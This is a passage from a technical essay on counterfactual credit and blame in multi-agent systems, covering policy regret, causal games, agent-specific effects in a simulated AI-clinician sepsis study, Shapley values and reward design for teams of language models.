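Researchers who study learning in games face the same choice when they measure *regret*, the gap between what a player earned and what the best alternative would have earned. The alternatives are usually to repeat one action in every round. *External regret* keeps the opponent's moves as they were, and *policy regret* lets the opponent respond to the alternative. If u_t(a₁, …, a_t) is the player's payoff in round t after making the moves a₁ to a_t, then

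external regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

policy regret = max_a Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) − Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

The payoff depends on earlier moves because the opponent may have reacted to them. External regret holds the earlier moves fixed and changes only the current one.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two measures can differ. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Suppose one player plays 100 rounds against an opponent who uses *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous move.

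A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent's recorded moves are one cooperation followed by 99 defections. If those moves are held fixed, always cooperating would have earned only 3 points, so always defecting was the best fixed choice and the external regret is zero. But if the player had cooperated throughout, the opponent would have cooperated in every round and the player would have earned 300 points, so the policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

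The results are reversed for a player who always cooperates. The opponent's recorded moves are 100 cooperations, and defecting against all of them would have earned 500 instead of 300, so the external regret is 200. The policy regret is zero, because a tit-for-tat opponent would have responded to defection with defection.

Someone who used external regret to explain the score of 104 would conclude that the player did nothing wrong and blame the opponent's 99 defections. Using policy regret, they would instead attribute the missing 196 points to the player's own defections, which provoked the opponent's.

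In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object that external regret is calculated as if the opponent were still reacting to the player's original moves while the player made different ones. They call this "not a feasible situation". A program can keep its external regret low by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. They write that such a program is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the alternatives it might have chosen.

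With policy regret, a player may not be able to find out how the opponent would have responded to other moves. Arora and colleagues prove that no program can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The opponent in their proof punishes one particular first move for the rest of the game, and the player discovers this too late to choose another.

If the opponent remembers only the last few moves, the player can repeat each action for longer than the opponent's memory lasts and judge it by its average payoff over that block of rounds. For most of the block the opponent remembers only that action, so the average reflects how it responds to it. With a fixed list of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Similarly, one planted error can show how reviewer B handles a slip, but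 to learn how B would treat a careless A, an experimenter has to keep A careless until B has had time to notice.

A player sometimes cannot keep both policy regret and external regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player's payoff depends on its current action and the two before it. If the previous two were the same, the player gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, the player gets nothing. Always repeating the same action earns 1/2 per round, and no other plan does better in the long run. But a switch would have earned 1 in every round, so external regret keeps growing, and the player can keep it low only by earning almost nothing.

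Arora and colleagues also show that this conflict disappears when both players use learning methods that keep external regret low and shift only slightly in response to the other's last few moves. Tit-for-tat doesn't qualify, because a single defection reverses its next move.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends these results to players who see only part of the state. The opponent has limited memory and follows a fixed rule, under which its responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy. If the learner's observations also reveal enough about the hidden state, the learner can limit the growth of policy regret to about √T, and no method can improve on that rate in general. The proof separates what would happen after each possible action by the opponent from how likely the opponent is to choose that action. An investigator needs both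 to predict the results of a new policy, but only the probabilities change when the opponent changes.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) allows alternatives that change over time or respond to the history of play. In the 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the best such alternative cooperates 99 times and defects in the last round, for 302 points. On the paper's payoff scale, two players who minimise external regret settle on mutual defection and earn 0.2 each per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, and their regret by the new measure is low. As with the earlier results, the approach works only under limits on memory, here that players behave similarly after similar recent histories.

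Tit-for-tat stays the same policy even when its moves change. One could likewise describe B as always reading more closely after finding many errors. The rise from 90% to 96% would then be part of B's policy, and an investigator could hold that policy fixed and still arrive at 0.04. Whether B has changed policy therefore depends on how much history the policy covers.

### Interventions before and after agents choose their policies

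B may also choose a policy in advance, knowing how often A errs but without having seen A's work. Hammond and colleagues model such choices with a *causal game*, a causal model in which agents control some of the variables. Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism variable* representing the rule that determines it. In the example, the ordinary variables are A's error E, B's catch C and the shipped defect D. Their mechanism variables are A's policy, B's policy, and the rule that a defect ships when nobody catches an error. Mechanism variables can also be connected by arrows, and an arrow from A's policy to B's policy means that B considers A's error rate when deciding how carefully to read.

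The modeller must also specify how the agents choose, for instance that each plays a best response to the other. Suppose that B weighs defects against reading time, and that halving the share of missed errors always takes the same amount of extra time. If A errs with probability e, B picks the miss rate m that minimises

e · m − 0.02 · ln m

The first term is the defect rate, and the second measures B's time on the same scale. The minimum is at m = 0.02/e, as long as A errs in at least 2% of changes. B therefore misses 10% of A's errors if A errs in 20% of changes, and 4% if A errs in half of them. These are the 90% and 96% catch rates in the table above. With these preferences, B completely offsets any increase in A's carelessness.

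An investigator can intervene after the agents have chosen their policies, by setting an ordinary variable. Setting E to 1 gives the 0.1 in that table, and also setting C to 0 makes the defect certain. The investigator can also intervene before the agents choose, by setting a mechanism variable. If the investigator sets A's policy to err half the time, B solves a new problem, and the probability that an error ships falls to 0.04. Hammond and colleagues point out that the two interventions differ in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order of moves in the game.

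In the paper's example, a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees that decision, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The game has several equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. In one of them, nobody goes to university and the system would turn away any graduate.

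If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the worker's expected payoff is between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the worker and the firm were playing. At the bottom of that range, the worker bears the cost of a degree and gets no job. If the firm knows in advance that the worker will go regardless of temperament, it offers the job, and the payoff is 3.5. The worker does the same thing in both cases, so the difference in payoff comes entirely from what the firm knows.

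When a game has several equilibria, a question about what would have happened may have several answers, and an investigator who cannot rule any of them out has to report them all. The investigator also has to choose how much of the actual equilibrium to carry over into the imagined one. Hammond and colleagues usually let every agent choose again, which is simpler, but they also describe a rule that keeps any policy the intervention could not have affected. If A had settled on a level of care before learning who the reviewer would be, replacing B should leave A's policy unchanged. Letting A choose again could mix a change in A's behaviour into the effect attributed to replacing B.

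### Effects that pass through other agents

With B's policy fixed, an error by A affects the result both through the faulty code and through B's reaction to it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) separates these two effects by replacing one action in a recorded run and defining three quantities.

- The *total counterfactual effect* is the change in the expected outcome when the agents and the environment both respond to the new action.
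- The *total agent-specific effect* is the change when the original action stays in place, but from then on all agents act as they would have acted after the new one.
- The *state-specific effect* is the change when the new action replaces the original, but from then on all agents repeat their recorded actions.

The last two don't add up to the total. The table shows this for the run in which A's change was sound and B approved it. The new action is an error by A.

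| Outcome | Total effect | Agent-specific effect | State-specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defect reaches users | +0.1 | 0 | +1 |
| A working change reaches users | −1 | −0.9 | −1 |

In the agent-specific column, the code is sound but B treats it as faulty, so no defect can ship, but B rejects a good change 90% of the time. In the state-specific column, the code is faulty and B approves it anyway. For defects, the two effects add up to 1, although the total effect is 0.1, because the state-specific effect leaves out B's ability to catch the error. For working changes, they add up to −1.9, because either the fault or the rejection is enough to keep a working change from users, so the sum includes that loss almost twice.

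The paper's decomposition theorem solves this by measuring the state's part in the opposite direction:

total effect = agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect

The reverse term is the change in the outcome when we start from the imagined world where A erred and B reacted, then undo A's error but keep B's reaction. The chance of a defect falls from 0.1 to 0, so the reverse term is −0.1 and the total is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. The chance that users get a working change rises from 0 to 0.1, so the reverse term is 0.1 and the total is −0.9 − 0.1 = −1. The formula subtracts the reverse term because it measures the effect of undoing the error, while the total measures the effect of making it.

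The theorem changes the agents' behaviour first and the state second, which attributes 90% of the loss of the working change to B's rejection. Changing the state first would be just as reasonable, and would attribute the entire loss to the faulty code. Both splits add up to −1, so the total is no reason to prefer either, and any percentages from this method depend partly on the order.

### A simulated patient and a delivery game

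The main example in the paper is a simulated intensive-care patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, an AI system recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A simulated clinician accepts the recommendation or overrides it. In one run, the clinician accepted antibiotics and ventilation at step 10, and the treatment later failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI and given blood-pressure drugs instead of ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

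Of that 0.82, about 0.374 (45.6%) comes from what the AI and the clinician would have done differently afterwards, and the remaining 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the treatment's influence on the patient's condition. The paper divides the agents' part using a version of the Shapley value, which gives the AI a larger share than the clinician. It assigns almost all of the patient's part to the patient's condition at step 13, because knowing that condition would remove nearly all the uncertainty about this part of the effect. Because this second division measures information, it identifies when chance mattered most, which may not be when the treatment did the most good.

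Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond later. On that view, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for not overriding, but not the other 26.5%, which passes through the AI's later recommendations. This split depends on the order in which one changes agents and state, so a hospital would need a reason for choosing that order before using the 73.5% figure.

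The group also ran a larger test on 600 failed runs. They found 8,728 single actions whose replacement would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. For these actions, the effects through the clinician alone and through the AI alone did not add up to the effect through both, with discrepancies of up to 95%.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effect through one agent in *Agent-Specific Effects*. They point out that a different recommendation by the AI might have saved a patient only because the clinician would have overridden it. The alternative would then look like a better treatment, although the credit belongs to the clinician. To measure the effect through the clinician, they compare the recorded run with a version in which the AI makes the other recommendation and everyone responds. They then construct a version in which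 the AI acts exactly as it did in the recorded run, while the clinician acts as if the AI had made the other recommendation. Any difference in outcome between this version and the recorded run must have come through the clinician.

In their simulations, the effect through the clinician shrank as the clinician trusted the AI more, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode it. An older measure, the *path-specific effect*, still attributed a positive effect to the clinician in that case. At a trust setting of 0.6, some alternative recommendations would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 points. For close to 40% of them, the effect through the clinician alone was more than 75 points. An auditor who looked only at total effects would mistake many of these recommendations for better medical advice.

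The decomposition paper also includes a delivery game on a grid, in which a language model, the planner, gives instructions to two learning programs. Both programs had been told to fetch a pink object and deliver it. The researchers forced one of them to pick up a green object instead, and the planner responded by sending that program to the green delivery point. The method attributed the entire agent-specific effect to the program that carried the green object. It attributed none to the other program, because that program did not react, and none to the planner, which did react but cannot change the grid directly.

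The planner's score of zero follows from the definition. The method holds fixed what the two programs do, so the planner's instructions cannot change the outcome. An agent that acts only by instructing others will always score zero, however good or bad its instructions are. This is a serious drawback of the method for teams in which one language model manages the rest.

### Why data alone cannot settle these questions

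A replay requires values for the noise terms, which nobody observes, but sometimes this doesn't matter. B approves every sound change, so we can't tell from the approval in the original run how closely B was reading, and the chance that B would have missed an error is 0.1 in every model that fits the data. This assumes that A's mistakes and B's have no hidden common cause. If both become sloppy before a deadline, B's 10% miss rate comes largely from bad days and would be too high for a day on which A got things right. An experimenter can avoid the problem by planting errors at random in A's sound changes and counting how many B misses.

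More often, the recorded run does contain information about the noise, and different models use it differently. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example. From state 0, a process moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The observed move is from state 0 to state 1. If the process had started in state 1 instead, how likely would it have been to move to state 2?

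| Assumption about the noise | Probability of moving to state 2 |
|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Separate noise for each starting state | 0.6 |
| Noise monotonicity, states in the order 0, 1, 2 | 0.75 |
| Noise monotonicity, states in the order 1, 0, 2 | 0 |
| Noise monotonicity, states in the order 0, 2, 1 | 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.65 |

All of these models agree on every probability that an experiment could measure.

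*Noise monotonicity*, which Triantafyllou and colleagues assume in both papers, requires the possible results to have a fixed order in which a higher noise value never leads to a lower result. The results can be laid end to end in that order on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability. The noise value is a point on this line, and the replay uses the same point. In the order 0, 1, 2, the observed move to state 1 means that the point lies between 0.3 and 0.7. For a process starting in state 1, points up to 0.4 lead to state 0 and the rest lead to state 2. Three quarters of the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 lies above 0.4, so the replay leads to state 2 with probability 0.75.

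The assumption is difficult to test. *Agent-Specific Effects* proves that a noise-monotonic model of any Markov game can be built with any order of results, so data on how often things happen cannot contradict the assumption. In the paper's test game, where six agents move through a network and the researchers knew the true model, some wrong orders led to large errors. Reversing the correct order caused little error, as one would expect, since neighbouring results stay next to each other. In the sepsis simulations, where nobody knows the true order, the researchers tried five other sets of orders chosen at random and found similar patterns. This makes the general trends more credible, but it doesn't show that a figure such as 45.6% for a single run is right.

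A *Gumbel-max* model does not require the possible results to be ordered. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes how it works. For each possible result, the model takes the logarithm of its probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. The result with the highest total occurs. A replay keeps random numbers that are consistent with the recorded result and changes only the probabilities. These models have *counterfactual stability*, which means that a different result can replace the recorded one only if the change multiplied its probability by a larger factor than the recorded result's.

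Lally and colleagues object that stability still permits implausible answers. In their example, the process could have moved from state 0 to state 2 but did not. The Gumbel-max model nevertheless makes state 2 more likely in the replay (0.65) than it would be without any observation (0.6). They add a requirement, *counterfactual monotonicity*, which prevents a result that could have occurred but did not from becoming more likely in the replay. States 0 and 2 were both possible, so their probabilities cannot exceed 0.4 and 0.6. Since the two must add up to 1, they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

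The models also give different answers about agents. In the earlier case where B missed a date error, noise monotonicity and Gumbel-max both give probability 1 that B would have missed a login error too, because B catches the same share of each kind and these models apply the same noise to both. Hammond and colleagues treat an agent's randomness as independent in each situation it might face, which gives a probability of 0.1. They adopt this convention for cases where nothing more is known about how the agent randomises. An investigator unaware of this difference could change the answer tenfold by choosing one method over the other.

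An analyst who does not want to choose a model can report bounds that hold in all of them. Earlier methods found these bounds by searching over every way noise could turn states and actions into next states. There are 27 ways for three states and one action, and 10⁴⁰ for ten states and four actions. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that give the bounds directly, and their method ran between 4 and 251 times faster than Gumbel-max on their test problems. The formulas assume that the analyst knows the true probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* covers cases where the probabilities are uncertain, and also includes bounds for the Gumbel-max model.

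The bounds for B and the login error run from 0 to 1, so they are useless, but in other cases they are narrow enough to support a claim. Suppose B also rejects 10% of sound changes by mistake, and we again ask what would have happened if A had made an error in a change that B approved. B approves 90% of sound changes and misses 10% of errors, so it would have missed an error in at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, of the sound changes it approved, and possibly in none. B would probably have caught the error, whatever the noise looks like.

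An effect that passes through one particular agent is harder to determine. *Agent-Specific Effects* includes a proof that when the outcome comes more than one step after the action, neither data nor experiments determine even the effect's average over many runs. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that future work could replace their single figures with bounds, though this would take more computing time. Until someone calculates those bounds for the sepsis patient, the 45.6% and 54.4% hold only under the assumed order of results.

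## Dividing a joint result into shares

Even if we know what would have happened without each agent, we still have to decide how to divide the result among them. Most methods start from an agent's *marginal contribution*, the change in the result when that agent joins or leaves a group. Engineers use marginal contributions as rewards to teach programs to work together, while economists use them to split a joint result into shares. It is often impossible to meet the requirements of both uses, because rewards have to lead to better behaviour and shares have to add up to the total.

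### Rewarding agents for the difference they make

Let G be the team's result and z a list of what every agent did. The *difference utility* of agent i is

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by a default action)

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) call one measure of an agent's contribution the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles how much the result would change if the agent had never existed.

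An agent that raises its own D_i raises G by the same amount, because the second term of D_i doesn't depend on what agent i does. This holds as long as the other agents don't react. If they do, the designer also has to reset everything affected by agent i's change to default values.

Rewarding every agent with the whole of G would have the same property, but an agent in a large team would struggle to learn from it. If 100 agents act at once, each agent's reward changes mostly because of the other 99. Their actions appear in both terms of D_i, so the subtraction removes much of their influence. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe this as a better signal-to-noise ratio.

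Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea in a simulation where 168 agents each choose one night a week to visit a bar. A night with y visitors is worth y · exp(−y/6), which is highest at six visitors. G is the total for the seven nights. The researchers compared three rewards, using the same simple learning method each time.

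| Reward for each agent | Average weekly result in a typical run, around week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| An equal share of the value of its night | 3.25 |
| The value of all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Difference utility, with staying at home as the default | 13.05 |

Agents with the difference utility found the best arrangement, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Agents rewarded with the full result also reached the best result, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a version where only one night counted, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with the difference utility. Agents given equal shares did poorly and got worse over time.

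The formula for a night's value shows why equal shares fail. If 24 agents come every night, each night is worth about 0.44, and an equal split gives each visitor 0.018, a small positive reward for coming. But with 23 visitors the night would be worth 0.50, so each visitor's difference utility is −0.06.

The difference utility guides behaviour well here but divides the result poorly. In the best arrangement, each of the 36 visitors on the six good nights gets about 0.034, and the 132 on the crowded night get almost nothing. These shares total about 1.2, although the week is worth about 13.

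To use the difference utility, a designer has to pick a default action, and Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that it is often unclear which one to pick. Their method, COMA, instead compares an agent's action with the average of what its own policy might have done:

score_i = Q(s, u) − Σ_u′ π_i(u′ | τ_i) · Q(s, u with i's action replaced by u′)

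Here u is the joint action in state s, Q is the team's expected result after u, and π_i(u′ | τ_i) is the probability that agent i picks u′ after observing τ_i. A separate neural network, the *critic*, learns to estimate Q, so the method needs no extra simulations. COMA holds the teammates' current actions fixed and lets all agents follow their policies afterwards. In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than other methods of the same family.

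We can work out these scores for the author, A, and the reviewer, B, who acts after A. On average, 98% of changes ship without a defect. Once A has made an error, the chance of avoiding a defect is 90%, so the error scores 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08. If B then misses the error, a defect ships and the chance falls to 0, so the miss scores 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. B's score is much worse because only A had a later reviewer to catch mistakes.

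COMA's scores help the agents learn, but they don't measure how valuable each agent is. COMA compares each agent with its own usual behaviour, so an agent's scores average zero however good or bad it is.

### Averaging over the order of arrival

To measure how much each agent contributes to the team, we have to specify what happens without it. Suppose that without A, a stand-in author writes the changes and makes an error in half of them, and that without B, nobody reviews the changes. B catches 90% of errors, whoever makes them. The success rate is the proportion of changes that ship without a defect.

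| Team | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.80 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.98 |

Together, A and B raise the success rate by 0.48. Removing A from the full team lowers it by 0.03, and removing B lowers it by 0.18. These *last-in contributions* add up to only 0.21. If we instead add each agent separately to an empty team, A contributes 0.30 and B contributes 0.45, which add up to 0.75. Neither total equals the 0.48 gain because the agents' work overlaps, and B would have caught most of the errors that A avoids.

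The *Shapley value* averages an agent's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the team could have formed. With two agents there are two orders. A contributes 0.30 if it arrives first and 0.03 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.165. B's is the average of 0.45 and 0.18, or 0.315. The two values add up to 0.48. For n agents the formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

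where S ranges over all the groups that do not include agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the result that S achieves. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The number of possible groups doubles with each added agent, so a team of ten has 1,024. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the calculation manageable by sampling groups at random. Their method represents an absent agent by a default action, so it requires choosing that default, which COMA avoids.

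### Changing the stand-in

The shares depend heavily on how we define an agent's absence. In every row of the next table, A still errs in 20% of changes and B catches 90% of errors.

| Instead of A | Instead of B | A's Shapley value | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author who errs in 50% of changes | No review | 0.165 | 0.315 |
| An author who always errs | No review | 0.440 | 0.540 |
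| An author who errs in 20% | No review | 0 | 0.180 |
| An author who errs in 10% | No review | −0.055 | 0.135 |
| An author who errs in 50% | A reviewer who catches 50% of errors | 0.090 | 0.140 |

Changing only A's stand-in also changes B's value, from 0.135 to 0.540 across the first four rows, because a worse stand-in makes more errors for B to catch. When a firm is deciding whether to keep A, the stand-in should therefore be the author it would hire instead, even if a much worse one would make both employees look better.

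*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also has to choose a baseline, in this case to divide a result among one agent's successive actions. The shares measure how much better the agent did than chance if the baseline is random actions, or how much it improved on a fixed reference policy if that is the baseline. For training, the paper uses the agent's own policy as the baseline, which shows whether a particular action mattered compared with what the agent usually does.

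The choice of default action matters less when the only aim is to train a team. Tumer and Wolpert's result holds for any default action, so a bad choice can slow learning but can't make an agent's reward conflict with the team's. In a report on who contributed what, however, a bad choice gives the wrong answer.

### Testing the four axioms

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a joint result, now called the Shapley value, satisfies four conditions known as the Shapley axioms. People often cite this proof as a reason to call Shapley values fair. How well it supports that claim depends on what each axiom requires in practice.

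*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole gain, as 0.165 and 0.315 add up to 0.48. This is necessary for dividing a bonus, but the effects of two agents need not add up in this way. Efficiency applies only to the gain over the baseline, so neither agent gets a share of the other 0.50 of the success rate, which the team would have had without either of them.

*Symmetry* requires equal shares for two agents that would add the same amount to any group. Each of the two German petrol stations therefore gets a 1.6-cent share of the 3.2-cent rise, which required pricing software at both. The shares would be the same if one station had paid a lot for its software and the other had received it free, because the formula depends only on results.

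Under *nullity*, an agent that adds nothing to any group gets no share. A is such an agent when the stand-in is just as good. But an agent that adds nothing to the full team can still get a share. Suppose the team adds a clone of B that catches exactly the same errors. The success rate stays at 0.98, and removing either reviewer doesn't change it, so both last-in contributions fall to zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies this as a basic weakness of crediting agents by removing them one at a time.

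Shapley values handle the clone better, but not perfectly. B and the clone get 0.18 each, and A gets 0.12. Together the reviewers get 0.36, up from 0.315, and A loses more than a quarter of its share, although nobody's work has changed. An investigator can therefore shift credit away from the author by counting one reviewer as two agents.

The last axiom, *additivity*, requires that if a result is the sum of two parts, an agent's share of the result is the sum of its shares of the parts. If reviewing causes delays that reduce the team's result by the equivalent of 0.05, B's value falls to 0.265 and A's stays at 0.165, which seems reasonable. But many results aren't sums. If a client pays only when two changes in a row are free of defects, we have to square the four success rates. A's share of the gain then drops from 34% to 32%, even though A's work is the same. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026),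 in *It Pays to Brag?*, also consider additivity harder to defend than efficiency or nullity, because the results it adds may depend on one another.

### Parfit's trapped miners

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that shares are a bad guide to what a person should do. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would provide just enough weight to lift them out. You can be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform.

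On what Parfit calls the "share of the total" view, each of the four rescuers saves 25 miners, so you should join the other three rather than save 10 people elsewhere. But the other three can save all 100 miners without you, so 110 people survive if you go elsewhere and only 100 if you join.

The view can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose there is no fifth person, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners saved would still be 25, so on this view you should leave. Then only 50 people survive instead of 100.

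Choosing the option with the higher Shapley value leads to the same mistakes. If you join in the first case, any four of the five available people would be enough, so each gets 20, while going elsewhere gives you only 10. In the second case, joining gives you 25 and leaving gives you 50. To choose correctly in both cases, you have to compare the total number of survivors under each option. But if people claim credit this way, the total credit can exceed the number of people saved. In the second case, each of the four rescuers can truthfully say that all 100 miners would have died without them, so together they take credit for saving 400 people.

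Looking at one person at a time can also mislead. If five people stand on the platform when four would be enough to save the miners, no one person's presence makes a difference. Parfit therefore also considers what people do together, and as a group the five save a hundred lives.

In a similar debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, Nuño Sempere argued in 2019 that Shapley values measure impact better than simple counterfactuals. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so if either had never lived, the world would still have had it. Simple counterfactuals therefore give each man no credit, while Shapley values give each of them half.

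Counterfactuals can also give too much credit, which matters when donors use them to decide what to fund. Suppose a project worth 100 goes ahead only if three donors pay 40 each. Each donor might reason that a payment of 40 secures a benefit of 100. Together they would spend 120 on something worth 100. Each donor's Shapley value is about 33, less than the 40 each would pay, so donors using Shapley values would all decline.

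Critics reply that a donor needs to know what the others will do. If two donors have already paid and can't get their money back, the third should pay, because 40 now secures 100. A donor who compared 40 with the Shapley value of 33 would wrongly refuse. If nobody has paid yet, the donors should decide together and compare 120 with 100. Comparing whole outcomes gives the right answer in both cases, as it does for the miners, as long as the donors correctly identify which decisions are still open. The case for Shapley values is stronger afterwards, when three charities report their achievements and a reader wants to avoid counting the same benefit three times.

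### Why fair shares can be bad incentives

If people know in advance how a team will divide its result, the division affects how they work. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström considered a team that can observe only its joint output, not what each member does. He proved that if the members always divide exactly that output among themselves, no division will lead them all to independently choose the most worthwhile level of effort.

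Suppose an extra hour of A's work would raise the team's income by £100, and A values that hour of free time at £60. The hour is worth working. But if A gets half of any extra income, A would receive only £50 and so won't work it. A will make the right choice every time only if A receives all the extra income that A's work produces. The same applies to B, and the team can't pay each extra pound in full to both of them.

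Holmström's solution is to bring in someone from outside the team. The members could share the income if it reaches a target, and the outsider would keep it if it falls short, so each member risks losing a full share by slacking. The difference utility also avoids the problem by dropping the requirement that the payments add up to the joint result. A designer can do this for programs in training because their rewards are just numbers that nobody has to fund.

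Doron-Arad and Mossel proved a related result in November 2026 about work that builds on other people's work. Suppose a programmer can write a feature from scratch or take it from an existing library. The version from scratch is worth 1 to users, and the library version is worth 100. The library supplies all the value of the library version, so the library's author gets all 100 in credit and the programmer gets none. The programmer would get 1 for writing the feature from scratch, so a programmer who wants credit will do that, even though the result is worth a hundredth as much to users.

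Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the same thing happens under any rule that gives no negative credit and satisfies efficiency, nullity and *submodularity*. Submodularity, which is weaker than additivity, requires roughly that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when considered together.

The proof first shows that efficiency and submodularity make credit depend only on the version the programmer actually produced. The unmade version adds nothing to the value users received, so efficiency leaves no credit for it. Submodularity ensures that including it in the calculation can't increase anyone's share, and because the shares must still add up to the same total, none can fall either. But to encourage the programmer to use the library, a rule would have to give some credit for choosing it over the alternative. The potential loss has no limit, because the version made from scratch can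 be arbitrarily close to worthless.

Dropping submodularity allows better incentives. One rule in the paper divides credit equally among everyone who could contribute to at least one version. The programmer then gets 50 for using the library and 0.5 for writing the feature from scratch, so they use the library. However, the library's author would also get half the credit for a feature that didn't use the library.

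The theorem shows that fair shares can lead to bad choices, not that they usually do. In the example, the programmer adds nothing to the library version. If the library were useless to users until the programmer adapted it, the Shapley value would give each contributor 50, and the programmer would gladly use the library.

### Credit in teams of language models

Developers who train a team of language models often give every member the same reward, based on the final answer. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares this with two alternatives on a single run in which members submitted claims. Two members had reported the same true finding, and a third had made only wrong claims. The shared reward gave all three members the same amount. Rewarding each member for its own success gave the first two full credit each for the same finding. Shapley credit split the credit for that finding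 between them and counted each wrong claim against the member who had made it.

Calculating exact Shapley values would require running the team in every possible combination, so several methods only remove one agent at a time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces one of these, called SHARP, for teams in which a planner assigns tasks to workers that search the web or run code. To credit a worker, SHARP hides its contribution and checks whether the final answer is still correct:

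credit = result with the worker − result without the worker

The formula in SHARP's own paper gives only the last-in contribution, although *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes SHARP as sampling different groups of agents. The last-in contribution would average 0.03 for A and 0.18 for B, while their Shapley values are 0.165 and 0.315. SHARP gives the planner a scaled average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero, instead of a marginal contribution of its own. It then adds these credits to a shared reward for a correct answer and a small reward for using tools properly.

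In one run, the planner had to say what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker found the correct figure, 92%. When SHARP hid that work, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned credit. Another worker, asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781, correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. Without this report, the planner leaned towards the party that the governor, Thomas Jefferson, later joined. The paper presents the second worker as an example of a harmful one, even though its report was correct. If the final answer is scored wrongly, the credit can also be wrong.

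SHARP's paper reports average improvements of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over other multi-agent methods. These are relative gains over each group's average score, and both groups include systems without any training. The strongest competitor, which uses only a shared reward for the answer, averaged 30.81 on four benchmarks, compared with 32.56 for SHARP. On one of these benchmarks, a set of 200 questions that require several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 47.00% with the shared reward to 50.76% with SHARP. Accuracy was 47.60% when only the planner was credited and 48.00% when only the workers were. Calculating the credits roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% less text per question.

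Even after this training, only 12.96% of the workers' contributions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 4.40% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The remaining contributions, about 83%, received zero credit. Some of them may have been useless, but a worker also gets zero credit if the planner or another worker could have supplied the same information, as with B and the clone.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to pairs of models. A Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem, and a Solver then writes the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus what the Solver achieves alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so its reward instead combines the pair's result with its solo result.

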